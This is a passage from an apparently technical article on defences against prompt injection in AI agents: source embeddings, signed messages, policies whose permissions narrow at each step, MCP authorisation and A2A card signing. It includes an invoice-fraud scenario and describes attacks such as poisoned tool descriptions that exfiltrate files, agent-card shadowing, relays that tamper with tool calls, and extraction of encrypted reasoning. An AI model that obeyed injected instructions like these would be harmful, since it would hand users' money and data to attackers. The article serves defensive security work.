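Engineers can still reduce what they leave to the model. If a tag changes with every query, an attacker can't reuse a leaked one, and a gateway can stop a forged label before it reaches the model. Software that parses the output can also discard a response that the model has correctly labelled as unauthorised. None of this helps if the model acts on text that is correctly marked as untrusted. In the invoice case, Peh's gateway would pass the attacker's email with a valid signature and an accurate "untrusted" rating. The model would still have to refuse the payment, so the objection holds for that last step.

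### A source vector for every token

A model starts by looking up an embedding, a list of numbers, for each token. The word "pay" normally has the same embedding in the operator's rules as in a stranger's email, so the model must infer the source from context. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that such a model cannot perfectly prevent prompt injection unless something enforces a separation between instructions and data.

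Wu and colleagues change the embedding itself. The host gives each token a source number: 0 for system, 1 for user, 2 for data and 3 for the model's own output. The model learns one vector for each source and adds it to the token's usual embedding. For token *x* from source *h*,

*e*(*x*, *h*) = *T*[*x*] + *S*[*h*],

where *T*[*x*] is the usual embedding and *S*[*h*] is the source vector. "Pay" in the clerk's request enters the model as *T*[pay] + *S*[1], and "pay" in the supplier's email as *T*[pay] + *S*[2].

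An attacker cannot forge this mark by writing text, because the source number is not part of the text. The host passes the model two parallel lists, one of tokens and one of sources, and the attacker influences only the list of tokens. Even if the email contains a perfect imitation of a system message, every token in the imitation still has the number 2. As with role labels, the host can still assign the wrong source, and it cannot mark a boundary it has no record of.

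Wu and colleagues trained versions of Llama 2 13B with special delimiters and with source vectors on about 50,000 ordinary instructions, then tested them with injected instructions to output the word "hacked". The hardest attack to resist faked an answer to the original task and followed it with a new instruction. It succeeded 93% of the time against the version with delimiters and 60% against the one with source vectors. After training on examples of injection, both versions resisted nearly all attacks of the kinds in those examples. Attacks with a less familiar layout succeeded on average 17% of the time with delimiters and 10% with source vectors. Scores for ordinary instruction-following differed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers limited robustness against adaptive attacks.

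### Rotating the embeddings of data

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, use a rotation instead of an added vector. Instruction tokens keep their usual embeddings. For a data token, the model splits the embedding into pairs of numbers and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

(*a*, *b*) → (−*b*, *a*).

An embedding of four numbers, (0.2, 0.5, −0.1, 0.3), would become (−0.5, 0.2, −0.3, −0.1). Real embeddings have thousands of numbers, but the operation is the same. The rotation is fixed, so it adds no parameters to train, but the model still needs fine-tuning before it can use the rotated tokens properly. As with source vectors, the host decides which tokens are data, so nothing written in an email can undo the rotation of its tokens.

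Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on 51,800 ordinary instruction examples, with no training against attacks. They compared ASIDE with source vectors and with a version that used delimiters and an explanatory prompt. In one test, they inserted an unrelated instruction into either the instructions or the data of 9,160 examples. A model scores well for separation if it follows the inserted instruction when it appears in the instructions and ignores it when it appears in the data. ASIDE raised this score by 12 to 44 percentage points over the delimiter version, while source vectors gave no consistent gain. Even allowing for differences in models and training data, this is a poor result for source vectors, the method used by Wu and colleagues.

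ASIDE also reduced the average success of indirect injections on four test sets:

| Test set | Delimiters | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, familiar attacks | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, unfamiliar attacks | 45% | 36% |

Some failures don't show in the averages. With ASIDE, Llama 2 7B became more vulnerable to the unfamiliar StruQ attacks, whose success rate rose from 45.3% to 50.2%. ASIDE made no difference on average against one of the four sets of direct attacks. Ordinary performance stayed about the same, except that Mistral 7B scored lower on one of the two measures.

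In the most convincing experiment, Zverev and colleagues tested whether a model trained with ASIDE used the mark at all. They gave the injected tokens instruction embeddings instead of data embeddings and changed nothing else. The model followed almost twice as many injections. Hines and colleagues had no comparable evidence for Spotlighting.

Zverev and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell instruction tokens from data tokens using the model's internal activations. With either source vectors or ASIDE, the classifier was perfectly accurate at the start of the model. In deeper layers, its accuracy with source vectors fell to roughly the level it had with delimiters, while its accuracy with ASIDE remained the highest. Marking every token keeps the signal from weakening over a long document, but it can still weaken from one layer to the next.

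### Repeating the mark at every layer

Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, address that by adding the mark again at each layer. If *x*ᵢⱼ is the list of numbers for token *i* as it enters layer *j*, the model replaces it with

*x*′ᵢⱼ = *x*ᵢⱼ + *S*ⱼ[*k*ᵢ],

where *k*ᵢ is the token's privilege level and *S*ⱼ holds the vectors that layer *j* has learned for each level. The model adds another vector after the last layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, three privilege levels require about 400,000 extra parameters, or 0.005% of the total.

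Kariyappa and Suh trained every version on examples of injection. Handwritten attacks then succeeded at most 1% of the time against any version, too rarely to distinguish the methods. Differences did appear under a gradient attack, in which the attacker has the model's weights and repeatedly adjusts 100 tokens placed before the injected instruction to make the output "hacked!" more likely. This attacker is far stronger than the one in the invoice case.

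| Model and training | Delimiters | Vectors at the input | Vectors at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, good answers only | 38% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, good and bad answers | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, good answers only | 88% | 36.6% | 22.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, good and bad answers | 32% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, good answers only | 77% | 19.9% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, good and bad answers | 13% | 4% | 2.8% |

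Repeating the mark helped in every case, although the training method sometimes mattered as much. Kariyappa and Suh report an improvement over the next-best method of 1.6 to 9.2 times, but for Llama 3.1 8B trained on good and bad answers it works out to 1.4. Ordinary performance changed little in most versions and fell by 4.2% in one. The method offers no formal guarantee, and the tests covered only single exchanges.

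Later papers extend these designs. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) gives each source a second learned vector. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) assigns each token one of four trust levels and trains the model on what the levels mean before training it to suppress injected instructions. In *Semantic Overlays* (2026), adding annotations to a frozen model raised its score on ASIDE's separation test from 23.3% to 97.2%, and the model still followed about 93% of the instructions it was supposed to follow. The success rate of attacks from TensorTrust, one of the direct-attack sets used to test ASIDE, fell from 50.9% to 8.5%.

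The results for source vectors and ASIDE come from models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, so they do not establish how the methods would work in the largest commercial models. An operator who rents such a model would have to rely on its developer to add the marks.

Most of the tests also asked for one answer to one prompt, whereas an agent must repeatedly read tool results and choose its next action. Wu and colleagues, Zverev and colleagues, and Kariyappa and Suh all leave longer conversations to future work, and Kariyappa and Suh also leave complex agent tasks.

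## Checking messages in software before the model reads them

With a trained label or a source vector, the model still decides how much weight to give a piece of text, and an attacker can keep rewording the text until the model gets it wrong. Code that compares two tags gives the same answer however persuasive the message is. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) bases its case for checking authenticity in software on this difference. In one of its examples, an agent reads an instruction to verify a system's integrity by finding its login credentials. The firm's own software might issue that instruction as a routine step, or an attacker might have planted it in a document. The wording is the same either way, so the model cannot tell which happened by reading more carefully and needs a record of where the instruction came from.

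Such a record is simplest to keep inside a single system, where one operator controls the software at both ends. The messages to check are the operator's notices, the prompts an agent writes for its own subtasks, saved memory, conversation history and the model's earlier output. Agents and tools that belong to different organisations also need a shared protocol.

### One notice and five deliveries

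Take the operator's notice that raises the payment limit for one day in June. The operator's control panel and the host software share a secret key, *k*. The panel fills in these fields:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Sender | Operator's control panel |
| Recipient | Invoice assistant, firm 212 |
| One-time number | 48213 |
| Time | Issued 12 June at 09:00, expires 12 June at 18:00 |
| Permissions | Change the payment limit and nothing else |
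| Body | Today's payment limit is €10,000 |

The panel joins the fields into one string, *m*, and computes a message authentication code. With HMAC, the tag is

*t* = *H*((*k* ⊕ *o*) ‖ *H*((*k* ⊕ *i*) ‖ *m*)).

Here *H* is a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string that changes unpredictably if the text changes at all. The symbol ‖ joins two strings, ⊕ combines them bit by bit, and *o* and *i* are published constants. The software first pads *k* to a fixed length. The panel sends the host *m* and the tag *t*, which begins 5e1c in this example. The host checks the tag by repeating the calculation on the message it receives, then checks the recipient, the expiry time and the one-time number.

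| What arrives | What the host finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The genuine notice | The tags match, the notice is in date and the number is new | The host accepts it and records 48213 |
| A forged notice with an invented tag | Its own calculation gives a different tag | The host rejects it |
| The genuine notice with €10,000 changed to €100,000 | The new text no longer gives 5e1c… | The host rejects it |
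| An exact copy, sent again that afternoon | The tags match, but 48213 is on the list | The host rejects it |
| An exact copy, sent again in September | The tags match, but the notice has expired | The host rejects it |

A guess at a 128-bit tag succeeds about once in 3.4 × 10³⁸ attempts, so being able to send unlimited messages gives the attacker no practical advantage.

Careless programming can still defeat this protection. If the panel joins the fields without marking where each one ends, a notice for firm 212 with the number 48213 produces the same string, and therefore the same tag, as one for firm 21 with the number 248213. Putting each field's length in front of it removes the ambiguity. The host must also check the tag before it records the number. Otherwise an attacker could send junk messages with thousands of unused numbers, which the host would record, and it would later refuse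 the genuine notices that carried them.

The key belongs in the control panel and the host's checking code, never in the model's input, where an injection could expose it. If the model has a tool that tags any text it submits, an attacker could get the false notice tagged without knowing the key, just by getting the model to submit it. The host should tag the assistant's own messages with a different key that identifies the assistant as the sender.

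With this in place, the host can refuse to put anything in a system message unless it has a valid operator tag. The programmer who copied every incoming email into a system message would have received an error instead of giving strangers the operator's authority.

### Permissions that can only shrink

Agents also write their own prompts. If a user asks for an analysis of quarterly sales, the agent might generate one prompt to search a report for revenue and another to take figures from a spreadsheet. An attacker who plants text in the report may be able to influence the agent's next prompt. Rajagopalan and Rao therefore have the software sign every prompt together with an identifier, a policy and a reference to its parent, the prompt that produced it. Each prompt also carries the text and signature of the user's original request, so software can compare later prompts with that request.

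The policy consists of a set of allowed resources, *A*, a set of denied resources, *D*, and constraints such as read-only access, *C*. When one prompt produces another, the software works out the child's policy from those of the parent, the tool and the organisation:

*A*(child) = *A*(parent) ∩ *A*(tool) ∩ *A*(organisation)

*D*(child) = *D*(parent) ∪ *D*(tool) ∪ *D*(organisation)

*C*(child) = the strictest of the three sets of constraints

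Because permissions are combined by intersection and prohibitions by union, a prompt never has more permissions than the one it came from. If the original request prohibits access to credentials, every later prompt does too, even if the agent reaches them through a search, a directory listing and a read that each look harmless.

Suppose the clerk's request lets the assistant read email and pay known suppliers, forbids it to change payment limits, and caps unapproved payments at €1,000. The assistant reads the forged notice, treats it as genuine, and generates a prompt to raise the limit and pay the €4,800. The new prompt inherits the ban and the cap. A reference monitor, which Rajagopalan and Rao call a policy enforcement point, checks each tool call against the inherited policy and blocks both actions. The monitor stops the attack even after the model has accepted the forged notice, which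 hierarchy training could not do.

If the attacker had instead asked for €900 and supplied a new bank account, a policy that does not mention account numbers would have allowed the payment. Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that their scheme does not verify intent or prevent the misuse of legitimate permissions, and they call policy writing its biggest limitation.

The published scheme also seems to have a gap. The enforcement point verifies the caller's signature and combines the policy the caller supplies with those of the tool and the organisation, but the pseudocode has no step that compares the supplied policy with the parent's. The missing check matters unless trusted host software derives every policy, because an agent with its own signing key could claim to have inherited more than it did. Rajagopalan and Rao say their scheme withstands such an agent.

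They report detecting 100% of attacks with no false positives and 1.8% overhead. The tests covered 24 attack variants in six categories: injection, obfuscation, reworded requests, false history, chains of tools and replay. The detection rate is hard to assess because they defer the full details of the evaluation until the paper is accepted. It also doesn't measure the cryptography alone, because the defence against the five variants that reword a forbidden request is mainly a language model that scores how far the current step has drifted from the original one. An attacker can therefore still try to get past the defence by rewording requests.

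### Hashes in the prompt

In *A2AS*, Neelou, Novikov and colleagues (2025) propose a lighter check as part of a wider security framework. Software computes a hash from each prompt's origin, content and metadata and writes it into a tag around the text. In their example, the tag around a user's request ends in 7c3d0c6d. The host can reject a prompt whose hash is wrong and keep the others as a record of what entered the conversation.

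A plain hash uses no secret key, so anyone who can change both the text and its hash can make them match. Neelou and colleagues compare their method with signing web requests using HMAC, which needs a key, but their description of the hashing module does not mention one. Without a key, the hash can catch accidental corruption or a change to the text alone, but it cannot show who sent the prompt.

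The other limit is that a correct hash doesn't show that the content is safe. In the framework's own example, a tool returns 1,337 emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward data to an attacker, and the software wraps the whole batch in a tag with its own hash. The hash is correct because the tool did return these emails. The assistant leaves out the malicious email because of separate instructions in the prompt to distrust external content. Neelou and colleagues leave benchmarking these protections to future work.

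### Proof that a model wrote its own reasoning

Many applications resend the whole conversation with every request, because the model's provider does not have to store it. The provider wants the model's reasoning to carry over between requests but does not want customers to read it. It therefore encrypts the reasoning and sends it to the application, which returns it unchanged with the next request.

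Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, states that each block of reasoning has a "signature" field, which the company's servers use to verify that Claude generated the block. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, the cryptographer Green (2026) examined these fields and found no sign of a digital signature. The fields appear to use authenticated encryption, which hides a text and adds a tag much like a MAC's. If so, only Anthropic, which holds the key, can use the field to verify a block's origin, and a customer could not use it to convince an auditor that Claude had reasoned in a certain way.

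When Green altered a block, the server rejected it. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's servers accepted unaltered blocks in other conversations and from other accounts, which suggested that each company used one key for all its users. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues found in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) that blocks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were interchangeable across conversations and users and, with some exceptions, across models. Reusing a block in this way is a replay, like resending the June notice in September.

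A one-time number would not help here, because the application has good reason to resend the same block on every later turn. According to the developer documentation in Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic now ties each block on its newer models to the system prompt, tools and messages that originally preceded it. If any of these change, the server returns an error or, if the developer prefers, drops the block. Each model can read blocks from only certain other models. Blocks from Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 also work only in the account that produced them or one linked to it.

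Anthropic's main aim was to hinder distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on Claude's output. According to its support article, also called *Preserved thinking*, people were editing earlier messages to get Claude to print its encrypted reasoning. Anthropic adds that tying blocks to accounts helps protect private information in shared or leaked transcripts. The check on earlier messages applies to every account for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. For Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026.

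The visible conversation has weaker protection than the reasoning. Anthropic lets developers add a turn written by another company's model without invalidating Claude's earlier reasoning, so text in an assistant turn may not have come from Claude. Genuine reasoning may also contain an outsider's words. Anthropic advises developers who delete injected text from a conversation to also delete every block of reasoning that follows it.

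Google's *Thought signatures* describes similar encrypted fields for Gemini as a "save state" that lets the model resume its reasoning after a tool has run. Gemini 3 models generally return an error if a tool call lacks a required signature. But Google also documents a value that skips this check, intended for calls that its service did not generate, such as those in a conversation begun with another model. The presence of a tool call in the history therefore does not prove that Gemini made it, although the model performs worse without the real signature.

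### Responses altered on the way back

The application also has reason to check that a tool call came from the model before running it. Many people reach a model through a relay, a service that forwards requests to providers, often at a lower price or from a region that the provider does not serve. Encryption protects each connection, but the relay decrypts the messages and can change them before passing them on.

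*Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 428 relays on public markets. Nine of them inserted code into responses, and 17 accessed credentials that the survey's researchers had planted. A dishonest relay is a much stronger attacker than the one in the invoice case.

Luo and colleagues built a relay that altered tool calls after the model had answered. They tested it on 60 attempts by five models to fix real bugs in Django, a framework for building websites. A hidden security test failed in 69.0% of the attempts with tampering and 10.5% without. The ordinary tests, which a developer would see, gave little warning, since they passed in 51.7% of the attempts with tampering and 58.1% without. Training the model better would not have helped, because the relay made its changes after the model had finished.

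Their remedy, sign-c, adds a program beside the model that signs each response and another beside the agent that checks the signature. The signature covers

*b* = ⟨*s*, *t*, *H*(κ(*q*)), *H*(κ(*c*))⟩,

where *s* and *t* identify the session and turn, *q* is the request and *c* contains the tool calls. (In this formula, *t* is a turn number and not a tag.) An old response fails the check because its session or turn is wrong. The function κ puts the tool calls into a standard form and keeps only what affects execution. It is needed because honest relays reorder fields and change spacing, which would invalidate a signature on the raw text.

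A relay could remove the signature altogether, so the checking program has to be configured in advance to expect signed responses from the provider. It must also get the provider's public key by a route the relay does not control. The relay can still refuse to forward a response, but the user will notice.

The check rejected all 411 altered coding responses and wrongly rejected none of 694 genuine responses from a separate benchmark. It added about 3 milliseconds to a median response time of nearly 18 seconds. The tests for wrongful rejection covered changes to field order and spacing, but not responses that a relay reassembles from a stream or converts between providers' formats, so wrongful rejections may be more common in practice. Luo and colleagues ran the signing program themselves, but model providers would have to adopt it for customers to benefit.

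Even then, a signature would show only that the model made the call. If the forged notice convinced the assistant to pay €4,800, the payment instruction would still have a valid signature.

### History supplied by the caller

Some applications store nothing between requests and have the user's browser send back the whole conversation, which lets the user rewrite it. Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History*, guidance for an agent-building toolkit, warns that a conversation can include tool calls and tool results as well as ordinary text. In the invoice case, somebody could insert a fake result showing that the clerk had approved the €4,800, and the host would give it the same label as a real result.

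The Python version of the toolkit has a more direct problem. If the last message in the history is a tool call, the toolkit runs the tool immediately, without calling the model. Whoever wrote the message therefore chooses the tool and its inputs, and neither the model's training nor anything else inside the model can prevent the call.

Strands Agents recommends building the conversation history from the application's own records, in storage that only the application can write to. An application that must accept history from a caller should remove any tool call at the end and check again after each removal, since deleting one message can leave another tool call at the end. This stops those calls from running directly, but forged tool results earlier in the conversation still reach the model.

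An application can also give the history to the caller and detect changes when it comes back. Rajagopalan and Rao do this with a chain of hashes. After each step, the software computes

*h*ₙ₊₁ = SHA-256(*h*ₙ ‖ σ ‖ *r*),

where *h*ₙ is the previous hash, σ is the signature on the request that authorised the step, and *r* is the result. A false approval inserted halfway through would change every later hash. The application has to keep the latest hash out of the caller's reach, since anyone can compute SHA-256. Software can check saved memory in a similar way, with a tag on each note that it verifies before loading the note into a new session.

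### After the checks

Once a message passes the checks, its text enters the same token sequence as everything else, so the forged paragraph enters along with the rest of the supplier's email. The host cannot reject every message that lacks an operator's tag, because the assistant needs to read suppliers' invoices and suppliers don't have the operator's key. Although the checks can guarantee that the system message is genuine, the model may still follow the email instead.

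The attacker's claim can also end up in a message with a valid signature. If the assistant summarises the email for a subagent and repeats the new payment limit, the host will correctly sign the summary as the assistant's message. The subagent can verify the sender and still receive the attacker's claim. Rajagopalan and Rao's scheme handles this better because it checks the eventual payment against permissions that the software set before the assistant opened the email.

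## Authenticated messages between agents, tools and organisations

An operator can put its own keys in its control panel and host software, but not in a supplier's agent or a bank's payment system. Suppose the office assistant passes the new invoices to an agent at an outside accountancy company, and that agent pays them through a tool from the firm's bank. The assistant is the orchestrator and the accountancy agent is its subagent. They communicate through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard for handing tasks between agents. The accountancy agent reaches the bank's tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools.

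The clerk's request now crosses three organisations, and each step leaves something unproven:

| Step | What the receiver can authenticate | What the sender only asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk to assistant | The clerk's login | Who wrote any text the clerk pasted in |
| Assistant to accountancy agent | The credentials sent with the request | That the clerk asked for this work |
| Accountancy agent to bank's tool | A token that permits payments through this tool | The agent's name and its reason for paying |
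| Bank's tool back to accountancy agent | The tool's web address, through the encrypted connection | The tool's description and the contents of its reply |

If the agent decided to pay because of the forged notice, the bank could still pay the attacker even if everything in the middle column were verified.

### MCP tokens that work on one server

In MCP, a server offers tools, and a client in the software around the agent calls them. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) points out that a typical deployment involves more parties than a user and an application, and that their trust relationships can cross several organisations.

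MCP handles permission with OAuth 2.1, a framework that lets people give a program limited access to an account without telling it their password. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the newest version of the specification, sets out the sequence. For the bank's tool it would go like this:

1. The client calls the bank's MCP server without a token. The server refuses and tells the client where to find the authorisation server, which issues tokens, and which permissions (called scopes) the call needs.
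2. The client opens a browser window in which the account holder logs in and approves the access. The client's request names the MCP server it wants to use.
3. The authorisation server returns a code, which the client exchanges for an access token. The client must also supply a secret it created at the start, so a thief who intercepts the code cannot use it.
4. The client sends the token with every request, and the MCP server checks that the token is valid, has not expired and names this server as its audience.

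Because of the audience check, a token for the bank's server doesn't work on an invoice-storage server, and vice versa. An MCP server also must not pass a client's token to another service. If the bank's server has to call a separate fraud-checking system, it needs a separate token for that system, as Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) explains. Without this rule, a server could collect tokens from its customers and use them elsewhere. Clients must always name the intended audience, but the protection depends partly on the authorisation server, and not every authorisation server can bind a token to that audience.

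The July 2026 version tightened the third step. An attacker who runs one authorisation server might trick a client into sending it a code issued by another, so the client must now compare the name of the server that answered with the name it recorded at the start. However, authorisation servers are only advised to include their names. If a server leaves its name out and has never advertised that it provides one, the client continues without the comparison.

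Authorisation in MCP is optional. Servers that clients reach over the web should follow the OAuth rules if they use authorisation. Servers that run on the same computer as the client and communicate through standard input take their credentials from the local environment. The trade site Forkast reports that the security company Trend Micro found 492 MCP servers exposed to the network with no authentication or encryption, which left 1,402 tools open to anyone.

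Anyone who holds a token can use it, so a thief's requests look legitimate to the server. The specification therefore recommends tokens that expire quickly.

### Names and handles in MCP requests

An MCP request can include the client's name and version, which the client supplies itself. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) notes that the protocol does not verify them and advises developers not to base security decisions on them. The same applies to the server's name in a reply. The accountancy agent could falsely call itself "Invoice assistant, firm 212", and the recipient could not tell from the field that the name was false.

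The newest version also dropped sessions, so each request is self-contained. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement suggests that servers needing to keep state between requests, such as a half-finished payment, should give the model a handle to pass back later. The handle is ordinary text in the model's input, so an injection could supply someone else's. The server therefore has to check on every call that the caller owns whatever the handle refers to, as guidance from the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, recommends.

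Another change puts the tool's name in a header outside the main message, where a gateway can read it and decide whether to let the call through. The specification now defines an error for headers that do not match the message body, because a client could otherwise get past the gateway by putting "read balance" in the header and "make payment" in the body.

*MCP's Auth Hardening*, from the network security vendor Tigera, gives a fair, if self-interested, assessment of the July changes. The changes fix real weaknesses in how a client authenticates to a server, but the specification still doesn't cover agent identity, permission for individual requests, delegation or audit.

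### A tool's description of itself

Before a model can use a tool, it has to read a description of what the tool does and what inputs it needs, written by the owner of the server that provides the tool. In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs showed that a dishonest owner could use this description to steal a user's files. Its example was a tool for adding two numbers, whose description also included an instruction to read private files on the user's computer and put their contents in the tool's input. The model did so, which sent the contents to the server, while the user saw a request to add two numbers.

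Encryption would not have helped, because nobody altered the description in transit. OAuth would not have helped either, because it shows the server what the client may do but does not assure the client that the server is honest. The Model Context Protocol specification therefore says that developers should treat a tool's description of its behaviour as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. It also says that the host must get the user's consent before calling any tool, but notes that the protocol cannot enforce these principles.

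The rule is awkward to follow because the model has to read a tool's description in order to call the tool. Software can be written not to rely on the description, but the text still enters the model's token sequence like any other outside text.

A server can attach annotations to a tool, which are yes-or-no hints about whether the tool only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether it deals with outside parties. A client might skip the confirmation prompt for a tool marked read-only. A Model Context Protocol (2026) post on annotations recounts that Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use an annotation knowing that it might be false. The designers decided to call every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it. If a server supplies no annotations, the client should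 assume the riskier answer for all four.

According to the same post, most clients in practice trust a server simply because the user installed it. GitHub and OpenAI have proposed further annotations for trust and sensitivity, and a working group is considering whether tool results should carry annotations too. That would put a trust label on the supplier's email itself, although the label would be only as trustworthy as the server that wrote it.

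A server can also change a tool's description after the user has approved it. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, lists the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface as an emerging defence. It adds signatures and version numbers to tool definitions so that a client can detect changes. It would not have stopped Invariant Labs' tool, whose description was malicious from the start.

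An honest server can cause the same trouble by returning text that an outsider wrote. In June 2026, Tenet Security disclosed an attack that hijacked coding agents through services connected over MCP, such as the error tracker Sentry. Forkast reports an 85% success rate for the attack across major platforms, including Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex CLI.

### Agent cards in A2A

In A2A, which reached version 1.0 in March 2026, an agent that accepts tasks publishes an agent card. The specification defines this as a document giving the agent's identity, skills, web address and authentication requirements. Before the assistant sends any invoices, its software reads the accountancy agent's card to find out where to send them and how to log in. Somebody who replaced the card could redirect the invoices or remove the login requirement, according to *Card Signing*, part of the documentation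 for the agent-building toolkit AG2.

A signature makes such changes detectable. The publisher removes the signature field and most default values from the card, then puts the rest into a standard form with its fields in alphabetical order and no unnecessary spaces. With *B* standing for base64 encoding, the signature is

σ = Sign(*sk*, *B*(header) ‖ "." ‖ *B*(card)),

where *sk* is the publisher's private key and the header names the signing algorithm and the key. The client puts the card it received into the same standard form and checks σ with the public key. As in sign-c, the fixed form keeps harmless differences in layout from invalidating the signature.

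The A2A specification leaves much of this to the two parties:

| Step | Status in A2A 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Publishing a card | Required |
| Signing the card | Optional |
| Checking at least one signature before trusting a card | Recommended |
| Rejecting expired or revoked keys when checking | Required |
| Keeping a list of trusted keys for known providers | Optional |
| Showing a client only the tasks it has permission to see | Required |

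Servers must also authenticate every incoming request, according to *A2A Protocol*, an online reference page. A2A relies on existing web standards for this.

The optional list of trusted keys is important because the header of a signature may include a web address from which the client can download the public key. An attacker could make a card with the accountancy company's name and logo, sign it with a new key, and give an address on their own website. A client that downloaded the key from there would find the signature valid. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* promotes signed cards as "cryptographic identity verification", but they verify identity only if the client already knows which key belongs to whom. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, explains that signing protects the card's integrity and that the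 client must decide separately whether to trust the organization behind the key. A2A has no standard registry that clients could use to make that decision.

Ghumare describes two attacks that use agent cards and credits both to the security company Palo Alto Networks. In shadowing, the attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address. In context poisoning, the attacker hides instructions in the card's descriptions and sample prompts, which the client's model reads when it chooses an agent. A client with a list of trusted keys would detect shadowing. It would also reject a poisoned card from an unlisted provider, but not one from a listed provider that had turned hostile or copied outside text into its card. Ghumare gives no success rates for either attack. Palo Alto Networks' *Safeguarding AI Agents* attributes the main risks to how people implement and use A2A, including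 how poorly they check credentials, rather than to the protocol's design.

The card's signature does not cover the messages the agents exchange afterwards. An intermediary that decrypts and forwards these messages could change them, as the dishonest relay built by Luo and colleagues did with a coding agent's tool calls. Their experiment did not involve A2A, and tampering would do less harm to an agent that only summarises text than to one that installs code.

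### Asking for more authority partway through

The accountancy agent may discover halfway through the job that it needs permission to pay €4,800. A2A and MCP both include a procedure for asking. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) therefore overstates the problem in arguing that neither specifies what should happen when an agent lacks the authority it needs.

In MCP, the server refuses the call and lists the missing scopes. The client can then request a new token from the authorisation server, which may mean asking the user. In A2A, the agent moves its task into an "auth required" state and explains what it needs. The assistant can answer, refuse, or put its own task in the same state and pass the request up to the clerk. Entering that state gives the agent no authority, and Ghumare adds that an approval for one step must not be assumed to cover later messages in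 the same task.

A2A recommends sending the resulting credential directly to the agent that needs it, over a separate secure connection, because every agent along the chain could read a credential passed back in their messages. If the credential has to be passed back that way, the specification advises encrypting it and making it usable only by the agent that asked for it.

Neither protocol can ensure that the clerk gets an accurate explanation. If the accountancy agent believes the forged notice, it may tell the clerk that the operator has raised the limit and that only a formality remains. This false message would come from a genuine agent through an authenticated channel. The assistant's software would be safer if it showed the amount, the payee and the bank details as separate fields taken from the proposed payment, and labelled the agent's explanation as coming from the agent.

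### Tokens that name the user and the agent

When the accountancy agent calls the bank, the bank may want to know both on whose behalf the payment is being made and which program is making it. OAuth has had a way to record this since 2020, when the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's technical standards, published a specification for token exchange. The holder of a token presents it to an authorisation server and receives a new one for the next service. Each service therefore gets its own token, which fits MCP's ban on passing tokens along.

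The new token can work in two ways. Under what the standard calls impersonation, it names only the clerk, and the bank cannot tell the agent from the person. Under delegation, it also names the agent acting for the clerk. In the invoice case a delegation token might contain:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Subject | The clerk |
| Current actor | The accountancy agent |
| Previous actor | The office assistant |
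| Audience | The bank's payment tool |
| Scope | Pay known suppliers |
| Expiry | In five minutes |

Under the standard, the bank bases its decision on the subject and the current actor. Previous actors are listed for information only, so the bank needs its own rule if it wants to refuse any request that has passed through a particular agent.

Permissions should shrink at each handover. If *S*₀ is the set of things the clerk may do, *S*₁ what the assistant receives and *S*₂ what the accountancy agent receives, then

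*S*₂ ⊆ *S*₁ ⊆ *S*₀.

Suppose the clerk can view statements, pay suppliers and add new payees. The assistant might get the first two permissions and the accountancy agent only the second. If an injection then persuaded the agent to try to add the attacker as a payee, the bank would refuse. Rajagopalan and Rao's intersecting policies follow the same principle, but here an authorisation server does the calculation. The OAuth standard lets a client ask for fewer permissions, but the authorisation server's policy determines whether every new token must have fewer. Scopes also tend to be coarse. A scope called "pay known suppliers" doesn't limit payments to €1,000 unless the bank has built in that limit.

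Companies have started to use a related method for MCP. With enterprise-managed authorisation, an employer's identity provider (the service that runs staff logins) controls which MCP servers employees may use. The Model Context Protocol blog explains that users get those servers at first login without approving each one. *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (2026), a developer's guide, dates the method's launch to 18 June 2026 and describes the ID-JAG grant it uses. The method gives administrators more control, but it also removes a prompt that might have led employees to question unnecessary access, such as an invoice assistant's access to payroll.

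Standards for agents themselves are less settled. The February IETF draft *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026) argues that A2A cards reveal all of an agent's capabilities to anyone and lack cryptographic proof of the agent's identity. It proposes a card whose holder can disclose selected parts to each client. The draft is a work in progress and was due to expire on 1 September 2026. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, argued in an October 2025 white paper that existing standards serve agents reasonably well inside one organisation but leave gaps when authority passes between several. In February 2026, NIST invited comments on a proposed project to apply identity and authorisation standards to software agents. For the accountancy agent, the firm and the bank therefore still have to agree on whose tokens to accept.

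### Messages between agents at OpenAI

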